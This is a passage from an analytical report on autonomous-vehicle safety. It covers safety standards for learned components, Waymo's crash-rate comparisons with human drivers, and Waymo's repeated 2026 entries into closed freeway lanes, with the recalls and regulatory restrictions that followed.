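- **Specification.** Engineers normally check a design against a written description of what it should do, which a learned model lacks.
- **Transparency.** A reviewer cannot trace a safety requirement to particular weights in a large neural network.
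- **Testing and verification.** Conventional tests check that every branch of a program has run. Mohseni and colleagues point out that formally proving a neural network correct is extremely hard, because its inputs contain so many numbers.
- **Performance and robustness.** ISO 21448 treats the model as a black box and recommends making it more accurate and robust. But the model will still make some errors, and may make more of them on the road than in tests.
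- **Monitoring.** Both standards suggest a runtime monitor. Ordinary monitors use rules to catch problems such as a software crash, but those rules do not detect a network that is confidently wrong.

Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the software methods in ISO 26262 did not apply to machine learning.

A readable planner would largely close the second gap and narrow the first and third, because reviewers could compare its rules with the requirements and in some cases prove that the planner meets them. It would do much less for perception. Mohseni and colleagues noted that designers mainly used interpretability techniques to improve a network or its training, not to support a safety assessment. Because they considered inherently safe AI far off, they focused on detecting errors and making models more robust.

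Standards have changed in the seven years since that verdict, and ISO/PAS 8800 now directly addresses training data and learned components. But guidance on assembling evidence does not make a network easier to understand, and more recent studies of written reasoning and internal features suggest that the second gap remains wide for end-to-end models.

### No rule requires a readable model

None of these standards and regulations requires an interpretable model, meaning one whose decision rule people can read. The traceability requirement in ISO 26262 comes closest, and it would exclude most modern perception systems if applied strictly to every learned component. Companies instead put the network inside a larger design and argue that the whole system is safe. ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as one property that may help such an argument. Under UL 4600, a company can use an opaque model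 if the rest of its safety case is good enough.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for people to interpret and use their output properly. But it mostly leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. Requiring that people can interpret an output is also weaker than requiring that they can read the rule that produced it.

Regulators tend to ask for evidence of performance. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, when California restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, it wanted proof that the cars could reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could provide that proof with an opaque model.

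There is a good reason to regulate by performance. Requiring readable models might exclude the most accurate pedestrian detectors, and engineers have not shown that readable ones could replace them. The disadvantage is that a regulator who can only observe performance may not discover a model's dangerous rule until the model fails.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless miles. According to Potter, it reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

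These figures come from comparing Waymo's crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police crash reports and estimates of how far people drive. Because many minor injuries are never reported to the police, Waymo's researchers adjust the human figures to account for them. They also adjust for where in each city Waymo's cars drive, because a mile in a busy centre is more dangerous than one in a quiet suburb.

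Chance cannot explain differences this large. At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 154 injuries in 200 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 28. The two sets of figures are not based on exactly the same measure, but even if the benchmark were off by a large amount, Waymo's rate would still be much lower.

Critics have several objections to the comparison:

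- **The company analyses its own record.** Outside researchers can check the crash reports, but they depend on Waymo for its mileage. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports and also found far fewer injuries over 25 million miles, although Waymo's researchers took part in that study too.
- **The cars are not equivalent.** Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the human figures include old cars with worn brakes. A robotaxi is also often empty, so there may be nobody inside to injure.
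- **The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.** This is a reasonable benchmark for the effect on public safety, but a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.
- **The roads may not match.** In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million driverless miles on ordinary streets, without freeways. That analysis could not show how safely the cars drive past freeway roadworks.

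The first three objections could reduce Waymo's advantage, but they probably don't eliminate it. Whether Waymo also does better on deaths is much less certain. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause only about two deaths in 200 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would give only 89% confidence that Waymo's rate was no worse, short of the usual 95%.

Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo would make the Waymo look responsible for other people's driving. But leaving out deaths in which the Waymo was not at fault would make the comparison with human drivers unfair, unless researchers also left out deaths in which the human driver was not at fault.

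### Tesla and other fleets

Public data do not allow a similar comparison for most other fleets. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but the reports do not include how far each fleet drove, so the public cannot calculate crash rates from them. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential, as Tesla has done with its descriptions of crashes.

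Tesla publishes its own figures for miles between crashes with FSD in use. For most of those miles, a person in the driver's seat was responsible for supervising. The figures therefore measure the software and the driver together, and do not show what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Tesla also compares fairly new Teslas with a national average that covers cars of all ages.

Tesla's driverless service is too new and too small for firm conclusions about its safety. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. After one million injury-free miles, a fleet's true injury rate could still be almost four times the human rate. NHTSA's reporting rule does not cover fleets outside the United States, such as Baidu's in China.

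### Entering closed freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks in 2026. This is the best-documented recent case of a recurring fault in a fleet with a good average record.

Waymo cars first drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, Arizona, where one did so on 11 April and five more on 19 April, according to NHTSA. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

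On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose Waymo sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall filing lists 13 entries into closed lanes in all. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported on 18 June that the recall covered nearly 3,900 cars.

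The first version of the filing, dated 17 June, described the planned remedy only in general terms (NHTSA), but an amended version from 2 July gives more detail. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff help more when a car entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

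Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. These probably include three cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

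Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, as Wilkins reports from the recall filing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November and made the decision public on 17 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every city where it offered them.

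On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. The second recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November. It was still working on the freeway problem and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

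Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries. The absence of injuries is important, but it is hard to describe the episodes as isolated when the filings list about 24 entries in seven months, some after two rounds of corrective measures.

### Sensing, maps, interpretation or planning?

The filings describe more than one possible technical cause. In June, Waymo said its cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a fault of planning and the second of interpretation. The November filing, as Wilkins quotes it, also describes failures of both recognition and response, with cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

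| Part of the system | Evidence from the filings | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cars drove between cones; no mention of sensors missing objects | Probably small |
| Maps and closure data | The Phoenix closures were planned, and the remedy improved how Waymo identified such closures | Contributed in Phoenix |
| Interpretation | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs or construction zones | A stated cause |
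| Planning | Cars gave other hazards too much priority | A stated cause, at least in the Bay Area |

The judgement about sensing is an inference. A car that passes between two cones has probably detected them, since otherwise it would be likely to hit one eventually, but the filings do not rule out a cone or sign that the sensors missed. NHTSA (2026) classified the June defect under self-driving software, which could cover perception as well as planning.

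Closed lanes are a difficult case for the checkable kind of perception that only determines whether space is occupied. US guidance lets road crews space cones along a closed lane up to two feet apart for every mile per hour of the speed limit, which is 130 feet (about 40 metres) on a 65 mph freeway. A car two metres wide fits easily through that gap, so a geometric obstacle detector such as the one Bansal and colleagues studied could work perfectly and still report that the way into the closed lane was clear. The row of cones means the lane is closed because of a convention among road users, which such a detector does not take into account.

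### Whether a readable design would have excluded the fault

A readable planner could have excluded the fault in priorities. Take the cost formula from the cyclist example, in which closeness to a collision has a weight of 7, lost progress 5 and discomfort 2, and each penalty runs from 0 to 1. Suppose engineers add a fixed penalty of 4 for entering a closed lane. A truck ahead then slows sharply. The planner compares two candidates, neither of which hits anything:

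- **Brake and stay behind the truck:** 7 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.7
- **Move into the closed lane:** 7 × 0 + 5 × 0 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 = 4.6

The planner would enter the closed lane. An engineer can see why from the formula and calculate how to prevent it. A candidate in an open lane has a total penalty of at most 7 + 5 + 2 = 14, so if the closed-lane penalty is above 14, the planner will never choose the closed lane while it has a collision-free candidate in an open one. This guarantee covers every situation the planner might face, not only those in a test. The planner can still enter the closed lane to avoid a crash, because it discards candidates that would hit something.

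The guarantee depends on the car detecting that the lane is closed. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so the planner would not have applied even a perfect rule. Engineers could write another readable rule, that a line of cones no more than 40 metres apart marks a boundary, but they would have to account for cones that are missing, blown over or left on the shoulder by workers. The rule would also depend on a learned network to identify the cones.

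Waymo could enforce the same priority without a readable planner, because its separate validation layer could reject paths into closed lanes. Waymo has not said publicly whether that layer checked for closures or why it let these paths through.

Readability would more clearly have helped the investigation. Engineers could rerun each entry with the lane correctly marked as closed to see whether the planner was at fault, as with a wrong forecast. Waymo may have been able to do this despite writing "and/or", since different entries may have had different causes and companies tend to word recall filings cautiously. But the entries after the June update show that Waymo had not found every cause, had not fixed those it found, or had introduced new ones.

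For now, Waymo is avoiding the hazard by not driving on freeways. Like the limits it set after the flood incident, this restriction removes the operation that creates the danger, so it works whether the fault is in perception or planning.

### How a good average can hide a recurring fault

Waymo's crash figures are consistent with California's decision because the two concern different things. An injury rate does not include cases where a car enters a closed lane and nobody is hurt.

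Even if some of the work-zone entries had caused injuries, the average would hardly have changed. The earlier estimate was 28 injuries for Waymo in 200 million miles, compared with 154 for human drivers. If one in ten of the 24 recorded entries had injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen to about 30, and its advantage would have fallen from 82% to 80%. Yet a one-in-ten chance of injury each time a car drives into a work zone would alarm the people working there.

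A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly. Twenty-four entries would be one in 1,000 if the cars had passed 24,000 closures, but one in ten if they had passed 240. Waymo's June filing does not give the number of closures passed. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes with fatal results, and without a comparable figure for them, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars are better or worse at this task.

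The 13 entries in the June filing were also clustered on three days, with seven on 18 May. When one person misreads a row of cones, most other drivers still read it correctly, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one after another may make the same mistake in front of the same road crew. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats each mile as an independent trial, so it overstates how much a fleet's record reveals about such faults.

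The school-bus problem has followed a similar course. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. Waymo can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still be worse than a careful driver at stopping for a school bus. Parents need evidence about that specific behaviour, and they would learn more from a few thousand recorded encounters with stopped buses than from another 100 million miles of ordinary driving.
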